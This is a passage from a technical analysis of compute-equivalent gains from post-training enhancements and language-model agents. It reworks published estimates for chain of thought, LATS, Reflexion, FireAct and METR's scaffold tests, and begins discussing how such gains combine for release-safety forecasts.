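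Davidson and colleagues considered the preference figure too optimistic because OpenAI had trained InstructGPT to satisfy human preferences. InstructGPT gained little or nothing on many standard language benchmarks. The figure of 130 comes from three of these benchmarks, on which the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

The estimates of one-time compute are mostly simple counts of tokens and should be right to within a small factor. Minerva's is an exception, because the 10% compares computing time for the 540-billion-parameter model, while the CEG of 67 comes from the 8-billion-parameter one. According to Lewkowycz and colleagues, the smaller model was trained on 164 billion further tokens, or 21% of the 780 billion used to pre-train PaLM. With voting, it also generated 256 answers per MATH problem, four times the minimum in the table.

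### Chain of thought and undertrained baselines

Davidson and colleagues estimated the CEG of chain-of-thought prompting twice, on two families of models, and got very different answers.

The larger estimate uses results from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022). The researchers put a few worked solutions in the prompt, which led the model to write out its reasoning before answering. On GSM8K, this raised PaLM 62B from 9.6% to 29.9%, well above the 17.9% that PaLM 540B scored without it. Google had trained both models on the same number of tokens, so the compute ratio equals the ratio of their sizes, and the CEG is above about 9. MAWPS, another set of arithmetic problems, gives the same bound, but there PaLM 62B with chain of thought only narrowly beat PaLM 540B without it, 80.3% to 79.2%. When the task was to join the last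 letters of several words, even PaLM 8B with chain of thought beat PaLM 540B without it, for a CEG above 67.

Davidson and colleagues based the other estimate on data from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which tested Anthropic's assistant models on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. They drew a line through the scores of the 52-billion and 175-billion-parameter models without chain of thought, then found the point on that line that matched the 52-billion-parameter model's score with chain of thought.

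| Benchmark | 175B without chain of thought | 175B with chain of thought | CEG at 52B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.05 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 1.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68% | 71% | 1.2 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71% | 66% | 2 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 59% | 63% | 1.4 |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 82% | 84% | 1.7 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 88% | 90% | 1.5 |
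| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 1.4 |

Apart from AQuA, the gains range from 1.2 to 2. Davidson and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the tasks, which involve less mathematics and symbol manipulation, and partly to how Google trained PaLM.

Google trained all the PaLM models on 780 billion tokens, which is nearly 100 tokens per parameter for the 8-billion-parameter model, about 12 for the 62-billion one and only 1.4 for the largest. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* estimates that a model with 520 billion parameters should be trained on 11 trillion tokens. Most of the extra compute for PaLM 540B therefore went to adding parameters without enough data to train them. A better-balanced model could have reached the same score with much less compute. The survey attributes the whole ninefold difference to the enhancement, although part of it came from Google's inefficient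 use of compute.

The Chinchilla loss formula gives a rough estimate of this error. With Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, the reducible part of the loss is 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. This is 0.279 for PaLM 62B and 0.234 for PaLM 540B. Under compute-optimal training, the compute needed to reach a given reducible loss is proportional to that loss raised to the power −6.5. The two PaLM models therefore match the losses of compute-optimal models whose compute differs by a factor of (0.279/0.234)^6.5, or about 3.

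| Models compared | Gain it was used for | Actual compute ratio | Ratio after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B and 540B | Chain of thought, GSM8K | 9 | about 3 |
| PaLM 8B and 540B | Minerva, MATH | 67 | about 18 |
| GPT-3 6.7B and 175B | Verifier, GSM8K | 26 | about 9 |
| 172M and 7.5B | Looking up similar text | 43 | about 140 |

The correction is approximate because it uses a formula for loss, while the benchmarks measure accuracy. GPT-3 has the same problem as PaLM because OpenAI trained every size of the model on 300 billion tokens, according to the figures collected in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022).

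In the last row, the survey instead understates the gain. The models in that comparison were all trained on 420 billion tokens, which suits 7.5 billion parameters fairly well but is far more than a 172-million-parameter model can use efficiently. Comparisons that start from today's small models would often understate the gain for the same reason. Llama 3 8B, for example, was trained on about 1,900 tokens per parameter, according to *Agentic Large Language Models*.

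Undertraining can thus explain a fall from 9 to about 3 for chain of thought, but not the whole fall to between 1.2 and 2. The rest is probably due to the tasks. Written reasoning can correct few errors on school science questions that the plain model already answers correctly 80 to 96% of the time.

The second set of estimates also has weaknesses. Lanham and colleagues didn't describe how Anthropic had pre-trained the models, so Davidson and colleagues inferred better training because the paper came out well after the Chinchilla results. To turn model sizes into compute, they also had to assume that the 52-billion and 175-billion-parameter models had been trained on equal amounts of text, the practice that unbalanced the PaLM family. And they had only two plain models per line, fewer than the three they had set as the minimum for fitting a curve.

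On AQuA, the plain 175-billion-parameter model scored lower than the plain 52-billion one, so the line slopes downwards and a higher score corresponds to less compute. This gives a CEG of 0.05, even though chain of thought helped the larger model more on AQuA than on any other benchmark, by 15 points. Davidson and colleagues called this estimate meaningless. The HellaSwag estimate may be wrong in the opposite direction. It is the highest CEG in the table, yet chain of thought lowered the larger model's score by almost 5 points. Either chain of thought had the opposite effect on the smaller model, or this line also slopes downwards and makes a loss look like a gain. AQuA was also the only mathematical benchmark of the eight, so the second estimate provides almost no information about the kind of task that produced the first.

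Chain of thought takes up to ten times as much inference compute as a direct answer, but the extra compute alone doesn't produce the gain. When Lanham and colleagues replaced the written reasoning with a string of dots of similar length, accuracy did not rise. Wei and colleagues had found the same on arithmetic problems. At ten times the compute per answer, PaLM 62B with chain of thought uses slightly more inference compute than PaLM 540B answering directly, so it saves only training compute.

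### Flat baseline curves

Minerva's results show how much a flat baseline curve can inflate a CEG. Fine-tuning raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score by 12.6 points on MATH and 12.1 points on GSM8K, but the survey's estimate of the CEG is 1,700 on MATH and 5 on GSM8K. Nearly all of the gap between the two CEGs comes from the slope of PaLM's baseline curve, which rises by about 4 points per OOM on MATH and about 29 on GSM8K.

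The MATH baseline is flat partly because it represents a developer spending extra compute on PaLM's original pre-training mixture, which did not include the mathematical pages and papers used to train Minerva. A developer who wanted a better MATH score would add mathematics to the mixture, and the baseline would then be steeper. The figure of 1,700 therefore compares Minerva's fine-tuning with a way of scaling PaLM that a developer aiming at MATH would not choose.

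TruthfulQA, a test of questions that tempt people into common misconceptions, raises a similar doubt. The 760-million-parameter GPT-3 improved more on it from WebGPT's browser training, combined with choosing the best of several answers, than from growing to 175 billion parameters. Davidson and colleagues put the CEG above 220. But Hoffmann and colleagues found that Chinchilla scored 43.6% on TruthfulQA without examples in the prompt, against 29.5% for Gopher, which had used the same amount of compute. Using the same compute better thus raised the score by 14 points on a test where growing GPT-3 had helped little, so the baseline looked flat partly because of how developers were then scaling their models.

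Wei and colleagues expected chain of thought to help most when the task needs several steps, the model is large and the scaling curve is relatively flat. A flat curve also inflates the CEG, so the CEG exaggerates the value of chain of thought on the tasks that suit it best. On the last-letter task, PaLM without chain of thought improved only from 2.6% to 7.6% over a 67-fold increase in compute, so almost any working method would have beaten it.

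Davidson and colleagues gave no CEG for Tree of Thoughts or for Parsel, which splits a programming problem into functions and searches over ways of writing them. The papers on both methods reported large improvements, but included too few results from plain models of different sizes to draw a curve of performance against size.

### Scale and the choice of definition

The CEG of a single method can vary widely with model size, even within one model family. On GSM8K, chain of thought lowered PaLM 8B's score from 4.9% to 4.1%, so the method's CEG at that size is below 1. At 62 billion parameters the CEG is more than 9, and a line through the scores of the two larger models without chain of thought would put it near 200. At 540 billion parameters, chain of thought raised the score from 17.9% to 56.9%, but there was no larger PaLM to compare it with.

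Davidson and colleagues calculated each gain only at the scale of the original experiment. The database lookup gain comes from a model with 172 million parameters, AlphaCode's from one with 300 million, and chain of thought's from one with 62 billion. If large models benefit more, as they seem to with chain of thought and tool use, the table understates how much they would gain from methods that researchers tested on small models.

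Because the gain depends on scale, the survey's definition also gives a different result from the alternative definition, the compute saved at an unchanged score. For PaLM 62B on GSM8K, the survey's definition gives a factor of more than 9. The model scores 9.6% without chain of thought. By interpolation between the chain-of-thought scores at 8 billion and 62 billion parameters, a model with about 12 billion parameters would match that score using chain of thought, so the saving is a factor of about 5.

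The appropriate definition depends on the decision. An evaluator who wants to know what an existing model might do with better prompting needs the survey's definition. A company that wants a product of fixed quality from a cheaper training run needs the alternative, because the published figure would overestimate its savings.

### Mixed families, selective reporting and the case for the aggregate

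Two of the survey's 13 estimates compare models from different families. Toolformer's base model, GPT-J, differs from GPT-3 in more than compute, and Orca's base model differs from ChatGPT in architecture and training data. ChatGPT had also been instruction-tuned, so it was not a plain baseline. These differences could make an estimate too high or too low.

Selective reporting is more likely to raise the estimates than lower them. Researchers who introduce a method tend to test it where it does well, and they are more likely to include a comparison with a larger model without the method when their method wins. Without such a comparison, the survey had no data for a CEG. Davidson and colleagues raised both points and warned that the highest figures might not hold on other datasets.

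Their procedure adds to the effect because they kept the largest ratio on each benchmark. This is sensible if every ratio is a lower bound on a single true value, since the largest bound is then the most informative. But if the gain varies with scale, this rule selects the scale at which the method did best. They also reported only the benchmarks they judged most representative. For example, the table leads with a CEG of 43 for the database lookup on one dataset, though the CEG was 8 to 17 on a second and there was almost no gain on two others.

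Davidson and colleagues replied that they had little confidence in any single estimate, but that many uncertain estimates can be informative together. Researchers can identify the worst cases, such as tests on which scaling doesn't improve performance, and correct or drop them. Davidson and colleagues considered the remaining estimates good evidence that post-training enhancements can cheaply match the improvement from one or two orders of magnitude more pre-training compute.

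Averaging reduces errors that differ from one estimate to the next, like the guess about ChatGPT's compute, but not errors that the estimates share. Several of them share an undertrained large baseline and a favourable choice of benchmark. Some of the evidence holds up after correction. The lower bound for the GSM8K verifier falls from 26 to about 9, which is still a large gain for 0.05% of the training compute, and the true gain may be higher. The survey is strong evidence that methods that use little compute can be worth about an order of magnitude of pre-training compute on tasks that suit them. It is much weaker evidence about the typical gain on tasks that weren't chosen to show off the method.

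Davidson and colleagues proposed controlled experiments to produce better estimates. Researchers would fix the benchmarks in advance, train one family of models compute-optimally, and test every size with and without the enhancement.

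## Estimates for language-model agents, 2023 and 2024

An agent is a model in a scaffold that lets it act, for example by searching the web or running a program, then returns the result and prompts it for the next step. Davidson and colleagues estimated the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of one agent, LATS. Eli Lifland and Joel Becker covered several more in a forecast they wrote with Simeon Campos for SaferAI's risk-assessment work.

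Both groups relied on tests, published by late 2023, of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and older models. Those models are long out of date, so the estimates are of little use for judging what a scaffold adds in 2026. The estimates also depend heavily on choices that neither group explained at length, such as whose measurement of the plain model's score to subtract.

Most of the estimates come from two benchmarks that a model can attempt without a scaffold. HotpotQA contains questions that draw on at least two Wikipedia articles. HumanEval contains 164 short programming problems, each with tests that show whether a program works.

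### How the agents work

In each round of ReAct, the model writes a thought, chooses an action and receives an observation. On HotpotQA, it can search for an article, look up a word in that article, or finish with an answer. *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning Acting and Planning in Language Models* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2023) includes a prompt example that asks whether *Arthur's Magazine* or *First for Women* started first. The model searches for each magazine in turn, finds that the first dates from 1844 and the second from 1989, and then answers. ReAct needs no training because a few such examples in the prompt teach the model the format.

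Reflexion adds a memory of failed attempts. The scaffold gives the model its failed attempt and the result, with an instruction to explain how it could have done better, and adds the explanation to the prompt for the next attempt. Suppose a function subtracts two numbers instead of adding them. A test shows that it returns −1 for 1 and 2, the model writes that it used the wrong operator, and the next version has a plus sign. Reflexion depends on a signal that something went wrong, which in programming usually comes from a failed test.

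In Parsel, a model splits a programming problem into functions and describes each one in ordinary language, along with constraints such as tests. A code-writing model then produces several versions of every function, and the scaffold uses the constraints to guide its search through the combinations. Eight versions of each of three functions take only 24 pieces of code but give 512 possible programs. On APPS, a harder set of programming problems, Davidson and colleagues report that Parsel solved 25.5%, while neither AlphaCode nor OpenAI's Codex exceeded 14.5%.

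LATS, short for Language Agent Tree Search, puts ReAct and Reflexion inside a tree search similar to AlphaZero's. Each node of the tree holds the question, the actions so far and their results. On HotpotQA, one round of the search goes like this:

1. Starting from the question, the scaffold moves down the tree. At each level it takes the node s with the highest value of V(s)/N(s) + w√(ln N(p)/N(s)). V(s) is the value the search has assigned to the node, N(s) counts the visits to it, N(p) counts the visits to its parent, and w is a weight, usually 1. The first term favours nodes that have done well and the second favours nodes the search has rarely tried.
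2. The model proposes five possible next actions. The scaffold carries them out and records each result as a new node.
3. The model reads each new branch and rates it from 1 to 10.
4. The scaffold continues from the most promising branch, proposing and rating actions in the same way, until the model gives an answer.
5. The outcome updates the value of every node along the path.
6. If the answer was wrong, the model writes a reflection, which the scaffold adds to later prompts.

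The search ends when it finds a correct answer or after 50 attempts. On HumanEval, each action is a complete program, so there is nothing to continue in step 4. The model writes a few tests of its own, and each program's value is the share of those tests it passes. After eight rounds, the scaffold submits the program with the highest value.

Zhou and colleagues also tested LATS on HotpotQA with parts removed or simplified. The full system answered 61% of questions correctly. This fell to 56% without reflections, 42% with a simpler depth-first search, and 37% without the model's ratings. Most of the benefit therefore came from the model's ability to rate unfinished work.

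*FireAct* (Chen, Shu and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and several open models on 500 successful attempts by GPT-4 to answer HotpotQA training questions as a ReAct agent with a Google search tool. This raised GPT-3.5's score from 31.4% to 39.2%, and adding plain chain-of-thought examples to the fine-tuning data raised it to 41.0%. The fine-tuned model no longer needed worked examples in its prompt, so the time per question fell from 9.0 to 2.7 seconds. The cost per question also fell slightly, even though OpenAI charged eight times as much to run a fine-tuned model.

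### The published estimates

In the table below, "survey" marks estimates by Davidson and colleagues, and "forecast" marks estimates by Eli and Joel. The forecast combines Parsel with CodeT, a method that has a model write tests for its own programs and uses the tests to choose the best program. The table gives inference compute as a multiple of the compute that a single direct answer takes.

| Agent | CEG on HumanEval | CEG on HotpotQA | Inference compute |
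|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct (forecast) | about 2 | about 4 | no estimate |
| Reflexion (forecast) | about 5 | about 86 | about 30× |
| Parsel with CodeT (forecast) | about 7 | no estimate | about 32× |
| LATS (survey) | >10 | about 400 | about 80× |
| LATS (forecast) | about 20 | about 400 | about 168× |
| LATS with ReAct (forecast) | no estimate | about 1,800 | about 168× |
| FireAct, on top of ReAct (forecast) | no estimate | about 5 | probably as ReAct |

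Eli and Joel reduced many of these figures to represent an "average task" before combining them into a total across enhancements.

Both cost estimates for LATS count model calls on HumanEval. The survey multiplies eight rounds by five programs and two calls per program, which gives 80. The forecast counts 21 calls per round, or 168 in total, and reports that the developers of LATS confirmed this figure as roughly right. At 168 calls, LATS exceeds the limit of 100 times the original inference cost that Eli and Joel had set for a post-training enhancement.

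The forecast applies the same multiples to HotpotQA, where LATS can use far more compute. The search allows up to 50 attempts of up to six steps each, with five candidate actions per step and two calls per candidate, for a maximum of 3,000 calls if the model never finds the right answer.

### Reworking the HotpotQA estimate

Both figures of 400 come from the formula 10^(39/15), where 15 is the slope of the baseline curve in percentage points per order of magnitude (OOM) of training compute. The slope comes from the results of Chen and colleagues, in which plain GPT-3.5 scored 22.4% and plain GPT-4 scored 37.2%. OpenAI had not published either model's training compute, so both groups relied on outside estimates of about 2 × 10²⁴ and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenfold gap.

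The 39 is the gain from LATS in points, and here the agreement between the groups is a coincidence. Davidson and colleagues took the best LATS score, 71%, and subtracted 32%, the score of ReAct in the same paper. Eli and Joel took a different LATS score, 61%, and apparently subtracted the 22% that plain GPT-3.5 scored in the FireAct experiments. Subtracting 22 also reproduces their figures for Reflexion and for LATS with ReAct:

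| Estimate | Score with the agent | Score subtracted | Gain | CEG at 15 points per OOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LATS (survey) | 71 | 32 | 39 | 400 |
| Reflexion (forecast) | 51 | 22 | 29 | 86 |
| LATS (forecast) | 61 | 22 | 39 | 400 |
| LATS with ReAct (forecast) | 71 | 22 | 49 | 1,800 |

Subtracting the 22% baseline combines results from two experiments. In the LATS paper, Zhou and colleagues used a different search tool and a different sample of questions, and GPT-3.5 scored 32% both with and without ReAct. Using the 22% baseline instead of the 32% one multiplies every CEG by 4.6. With the 32% baseline, the gain from ReAct is zero and its CEG is 1, although the FireAct results do support a CEG of about 4.

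The label "LATS with ReAct" is also wrong. LATS already used ReAct prompts when it scored 61%. To reach 71%, it first tried to answer by chain of thought without looking anything up, and switched to ReAct only if that failed. The comparison therefore measures the effect of adding chain of thought to a system that already included ReAct. Eli and Joel took it as the effect of adding ReAct. They were surprised that ReAct seemed to add as much on top of LATS as it did alone, and they treated this as evidence that gains from different enhancements multiply.

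The next table uses the baseline of 32% throughout and varies the slope.

| System | Gain | CEG at 10 points per OOM | CEG at 15 | CEG at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexion | 19 | 79 | 18 | 9 |
| LATS, ReAct prompts | 29 | 790 | 86 | 28 |
| LATS, chain of thought then ReAct | 39 | 7,900 | 400 | 89 |

Slopes of 10 and 20 are both plausible. Chen and colleagues tested the two models on 500 questions. If the errors in the models' scores were independent, the slope could be from about 9 to 20 points, though using the same questions for both models probably narrows that range. The slope also depends on the prompt. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the score rose by 14.8 points with plain prompts, 17.0 with chain of thought and 10.6 with ReAct. Davidson and colleagues described their estimate as a comparison of LATS with ReAct, which calls for the ReAct slope. Using that slope would raise their estimate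 from 400 to about 4,800.

The assumed tenfold compute gap matters almost as much. The same scores would give a CEG of 66 if OpenAI had used 5 times as much compute for GPT-4 as for GPT-3.5, and 2,400 if it had used 20 times as much. Some of the 15 points may also come from better data or methods rather than more compute.

The LATS scores come from only 100 questions, so each has a margin of error of nearly ten points. At 15 points per OOM, an error of that size changes the CEG by a factor of about four. Plain GPT-4 scored only 37%, so estimating the CEG for a system that scores 71% requires extending the line far beyond the data. Davidson and colleagues called their estimate "very uncertain" because they had only two data points for the line.

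Comparing LATS to a single plain answer is also unfair because LATS gets feedback on whether each finished attempt was right and can try again, while the plain model gets neither advantage. Zhou and colleagues ran a fairer comparison by giving ReAct 50 attempts, which raised its score from 32% to only 38%. LATS scored 61% with the same prompts and number of attempts. The 23-point difference is good evidence that the search helped beyond allowing repeated attempts, and it converts to a CEG of 14 to 200 for slopes between 20 and 10. This estimate applies only where the agent can get feedback that an attempt has failed.

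The FireAct estimate is more reliable because it needs no extrapolation. With ReAct prompts, GPT-3.5 scored 31.4% and GPT-4 scored 42.0%, while fine-tuned GPT-3.5 scored 39.2% or 41.0%. Interpolating between the two ReAct scores gives fine-tuning a CEG between 5 and 8, still assuming the tenfold compute gap. As with Orca, the gain depends on a stronger teacher, so it was not available for GPT-4 itself.

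### Reworking the HumanEval estimates

Davidson and colleagues gave only a lower bound for the CEG of LATS on HumanEval. GPT-3.5 with LATS scored 86.9%, and plain GPT-4 scored 80.1% in the same paper. Assuming again that GPT-4 had ten times the training compute of GPT-3.5, the CEG is more than 10.

Eli and Joel fitted an S-curve to the scores of plain models from GPT-Neo to GPT-4. On such a curve the CEG is

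10^((L(p\*) − L(p))/k), with L(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)),

where p and p\* are the scores without and with the agent and k = 1.164 is the fitted steepness. For GPT-3.5 they used a plain score of 48.1%. ReAct scored 56.9%, which gives a CEG of 2, and Reflexion scored 68.1%, which gives 5. These match their published figures. For LATS the formula gives 49 on GPT-3.5 and 19 on GPT-4, so their figure of 20 fits only the larger model.

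The results for GPT-4 depend on which plain score is used. Eli and Joel collected four published scores, ranging from 67%, reported by OpenAI, to 87%, and got an average of 79%. The table shows how the choice of score affects both calculations for LATS. The last column uses the 94.4% that Zhou and colleagues reported for GPT-4 with LATS.

| Plain GPT-4 score | CEG of LATS on GPT-3.5, by the survey's method | CEG of LATS on GPT-4, on the forecast's curve |
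|---|---|---|
| 67% | >10 | 66 |
| 80% | >10 | 17 |
| 82% | >10 | 13 |
| 87% | no lower bound | 6 |

At 87%, plain GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 with LATS are practically tied, so the CEG would be about 10. The estimate for Parsel also depends heavily on the baseline score. GPT-4 with Parsel and CodeT scored 85.1%, which gives a CEG of about 8 against a plain score of 67% but only about 2 against the average of 79%.

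### Simple baselines at matched cost

An independent test at Princeton cast more doubt on the HumanEval gains. In *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues reran several coding agents and recorded what they cost. They suspected that much of the improvement came from giving the agents several chances to pass a test, which doesn't require reflection or tree search.

To check this, they built three simple alternatives that use the example tests supplied with each problem. "Retry" asks the same model up to five times and stops when a program passes. "Warming" does the same but raises the temperature, the setting that controls how random the output is, so later attempts differ more. "Escalation" starts with the cheap model Llama-3 8B and switches to a more expensive one each time a program fails, ending with GPT-4.

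They ran the main experiment on versions of the models from April 2024. Warming was about as accurate as the best agent. Reflexion and LDB, an agent that debugs its own code, cost over 50% more than warming, and LATS cost over 50 times more. Newer models might have seen the HumanEval problems in training, so Kapoor and colleagues repeated the test with versions from June 2023:

| System | Score | Cost for the whole benchmark |
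|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, one answer | 75.2% | $0.04 |
| GPT-3.5 with LATS | 77.4% | $8.97 |
| GPT-4, one answer | 86.5% | $2.94 |
| GPT-4 with Reflexion | 80.2% | $8.29 |
| GPT-4 with LATS | 83.5% | $360.02 |
| GPT-4 with LDB | 91.2% | $9.31 |
| GPT-4 with retry | 88.8% | $3.95 |
| GPT-4 with warming | 90.6% | $3.88 |
| Escalation | 87.6% | $0.42 |

These scores don't support the survey's lower bound, because GPT-3.5 with LATS scored below plain GPT-4. LATS added only 2.2 points to GPT-3.5's score, while switching to GPT-4 added 11.3. Linear interpolation between the two models gives LATS a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of about 1.6. On GPT-4, both LATS and Reflexion lowered the score, so their CEGs are below 1. Warming cost a third more and raised GPT-4's score by about 4 points, a gain that corresponds to a CEG of about 2 on the forecast's curve.

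LATS with GPT-4 cost about 120 times as much as a single GPT-4 answer, which is between the two published multiples of 80 and 168. LATS with GPT-3.5 cost more than 200 times as much as a single GPT-3.5 answer, which is above both. It also cost three times as much as plain GPT-4 and gave a worse result.

The largest difference from the earlier results is the baseline. Plain GPT-3.5 scored 75% here but 48% in OpenAI's figures, probably because the prompt and model version differed. A scaffold can add much less to a score of 75% than to one of 48%. Errors in the original evaluation also contributed to the difference. Kapoor and colleagues found that the LATS code had marked some incorrect programs as correct, and that its developers had left out one problem. When they repeated the test, GPT-3.5 with LATS was still running on that problem after five hours, so they counted it as wrong.

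Andy Zhou of the LATS team and Karthik Narasimhan of the Reflexion team commented on a draft of the criticism. Zhou and colleagues had already acknowledged in their paper that LATS takes more compute than simpler methods, and recommended it for difficult tasks or where performance matters more than efficiency. Kapoor and colleagues accepted that reflection and planning might help on harder problems, such as the real software issues in SWE-bench. Their results therefore undermine the CEGs on HumanEval, where a plain model already solved most problems, but they don't show what the same methods could do on other tasks.

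In a second experiment, Kapoor and colleagues showed that an agent's cost can also depend on how its developer tunes it. They tested agents on HotpotQA using DSPy, a framework that selects worked examples for an agent's prompt. DSPy's standard settings improved accuracy but made the prompts long. They then searched for prompts that were both accurate and short, which cut the running cost of a GPT-3.5 agent by 53% with similar accuracy. The search cost about $2.70, which the savings repaid after roughly 1,300 questions. An estimate based on the standard settings would have overstated the cost of the same gain.

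High costs also explain why so few of these scores came with error bars. The developers of SWE-Agent, a scaffold for software tasks, let it spend up to $4 per task, so one run through SWE-bench, which has more than 2,000 tasks, could cost over $8,000. Cost reporting has since become more common. According to *EarlyEval* (2026), the OpenHands Index, a public leaderboard, records what recent models cost to run on five software benchmarks. *SLR-Eval* (2026), a test of software design, plots the scores of 23 agents against their costs. One setting of Claude Opus 5.5 reached 61% of the top score for 10% of the cost.

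### Tasks a bare model cannot attempt

HumanEval and HotpotQA were convenient because a plain model can at least write a program or guess an answer. It can't attempt many agent tasks. WebShop, which Zhou and colleagues also used, is a simulated online store where the agent has to search for and buy a product that fits a description by clicking through pages. A model that can only return text to a user would fail at any size, so its baseline curve stays at zero and the CEG is undefined. For the same reason, Davidson and colleagues gave no estimates for agents that played Minecraft or carried out chemistry experiments.

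An infinite compute-equivalent gain (CEG) would also be misleading, because it would reflect only the missing connection to the store. Eli and Joel made a similar point about the internet. Even a future GPT-6 without internet access would struggle to beat GPT-4 with access on tasks that require taking actions online, but we would learn little from that about how capable either model is.

Davidson and colleagues proposed using a simple agent, such as a model with basic tools, as the baseline instead of the bare model. The compute-equivalent gain is then the factor by which the pre-training compute of the simple agent's model would have to increase for the simple agent to match the better one. Estimating this factor requires scores for the simple agent with models of several sizes, which few researchers had published. On WebShop, for example, LATS averaged 75.9 points and ReAct 53.8, but both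 used GPT-3.5. Results from one model don't show how scores change with pre-training compute, so the 22-point gain can't be converted.

The FireAct experiments contain enough data for a rough example on HotpotQA. With ReAct prompts, three sizes of the open model CodeLlama scored 17.4%, 20.8% and 22.2%. After fine-tuning on agent examples, the smallest, with 7 billion parameters, scored 27.8%, more than the largest, with 34 billion, scored with prompts alone. If Meta trained both on the same amount of text, the CEG of the fine-tuning is more than 5. This bound compares models from one family and doesn't require an estimate of OpenAI's compute.

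Comparing agents also creates a new way to inflate the result, since a developer can write knowledge of the benchmark into the scaffold. Kapoor and colleagues examined STeP, then the leading agent on WebArena, a benchmark with copies of real websites. STeP scored 35.8%, more than twice the score of the best agent in the original WebArena paper, but its developers had written rules for the specific tasks. To open a user's profile on the copy of Reddit, for instance, STeP added a fixed ending to the web address. This rule saves the model some work on WebArena but fails if the site changes its addresses. In principle, a lookup table could get a perfect score on many agent benchmarks, and its CEG would be as high as the baseline curve allowed. Keeping some tasks secret from developers prevents this, but most of the 17 agent benchmarks that Kapoor and colleagues surveyed had no suitable secret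 set.

### METR's test of March 2024

METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, came closer to the proposed comparison in March 2024. It measured how much OpenAI's post-training had improved GPT-4 as an agent, and how much further METR's staff could improve it with better scaffolds. All the agents could run code, so the comparison didn't depend on a bare model.

The test had 195 tasks, including programming puzzles, repairs to faulty servers, small web services and questions that required research. METR had not used any of them while developing its agents. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task, which was enough for its success rate to level off.

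METR first put three versions of GPT-4 into the same basic scaffold, which could run Python and system commands. It then kept the most recent version and improved the scaffold. One change added tools for browsing, editing files and organising the model's reasoning. In the most advanced agent, the model proposed eight actions at each step, and a verifier trained on 8,947 human ratings chose among them.

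| Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 before post-training, basic scaffold | 5% (±2) |
| GPT-4 of June 2023, basic scaffold | 30% (±6) |
| GPT-4 of June 2023, METR's best scaffold | 38% (±6) |

OpenAI's post-training improved agent performance about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold. The gain from METR's own work was much smaller and not statistically significant. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to improve an agent dramatically once the developer has competently fine-tuned its model for agent tasks.

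METR didn't convert these gains into compute. With the tenfold gap used in the other estimates, OpenAI's post-training would have a CEG of about 10 and METR's scaffold work a CEG of about 2, though the data are also consistent with a CEG of 1 for the scaffold work. The figure of 10 may be too low, because the slope comes from two post-trained models and base models might improve more slowly with size.

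METR's test gives a much lower value for scaffolds than the HotpotQA estimates, partly because its tasks didn't let agents submit several answers and learn whether each was right. METR left out Reflexion and LATS because both assume that agents can do this. The versions of ReAct and AutoGPT that METR ran performed noticeably worse than its own basic scaffold with the same model, so a more elaborate scaffold could have a CEG below 1 relative to a simple one.

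Some of METR's choices may have exaggerated the gains. Its staff spent only a day or two improving the prompts for the original GPT-4, so the starting score of 5% was probably too low. For some groups of tasks, they included only those on which they had checked that a GPT-4 agent could succeed at least occasionally, which tends to widen the differences between agents. Other factors may have made the gains look smaller. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service, and it left several obvious techniques untried. It had also put more effort into its GPT-4 agents than its GPT-3.5 ones, which may have widened the gap between the two models and made the post-training gain look smaller by comparison.

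## Adding gains together for forecasts and safety margins, from 2024

A compute-equivalent gain (CEG) measures the gain from one enhancement, such as a verifier or a web browser. Someone deciding whether to publish a model's parameters needs to know the combined gain from all enhancements, including ones not yet invented. Once the parameters are published or stolen, anyone who has them can build a new scaffold for the model or fine-tune it on new data, and the developer can't take the model back. A model that can't help with a dangerous task at release might therefore be able to a year later, without any further pre-training.

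In March 2024 Eli and Joel tried to estimate the total compute-equivalent gain (CEG) from enhancements. They imagined a grid, with models of successive dates along one side and enhancements of successive dates along the other. The industry moves diagonally across the grid because developers improve both at once. A released model moves only along the enhancement side, because it stays the same while the enhancements get better. The total CEG expresses that movement as extra training compute. If last year's model with this year's enhancements performs as well as a model with N orders of magnitude more training compute and last year's enhancements, the year's new enhancements have a total CEG of N orders of magnitude.

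### The "average task"

The published gains came from different tests, so Eli and Joel first adjusted each one to an "average task", a hypothetical mean of the tasks that matter for forecasting risk. They judged five groups of benchmarks most relevant: question answering, common-sense reasoning, mathematics, coding, and collections that mix many tests. They counted a fifth of an enhancement's CEG if it helped in only one group, and two-fifths if it helped in two. For WebGPT's browser, they estimated a CEG of about 20 on question answering and multiplied it by two-fifths to get 8.

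This rule gives misleading results for small gains. A CEG of 1 means no improvement, yet the rule converts a CEG of 4 on coding alone to 0.8, a loss. Averaging the orders of magnitude avoids this problem by converting the 4 to 4^(1/5), or about 1.3. With this method, WebGPT's 20 becomes about 3.3 instead of 8.

They settled most of the values by judgement. They gave InstructGPT a 30-fold gain, a compromise between more than 3,900-fold for human preference and no gain on many language benchmarks. For solved examples in the prompt, they used the full 26-fold gain from one collection of tests, although two of eight other tasks showed gains above 200-fold and the other six showed gains between 1-fold and 2-fold. They warned that selective reporting could make even a careful average of published gains too high for typical tasks.

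### Composability

Two gains multiply only if the enhancements correct different errors. Suppose a baseline curve rises by 20 points per order of magnitude of pre-training compute, and two enhancements each add 10 points, so each has a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of 3.2. If they add 20 points together, the joint CEG is 10, the product of the two. If they correct many of the same errors and add only 14 points together, the joint CEG is 5.

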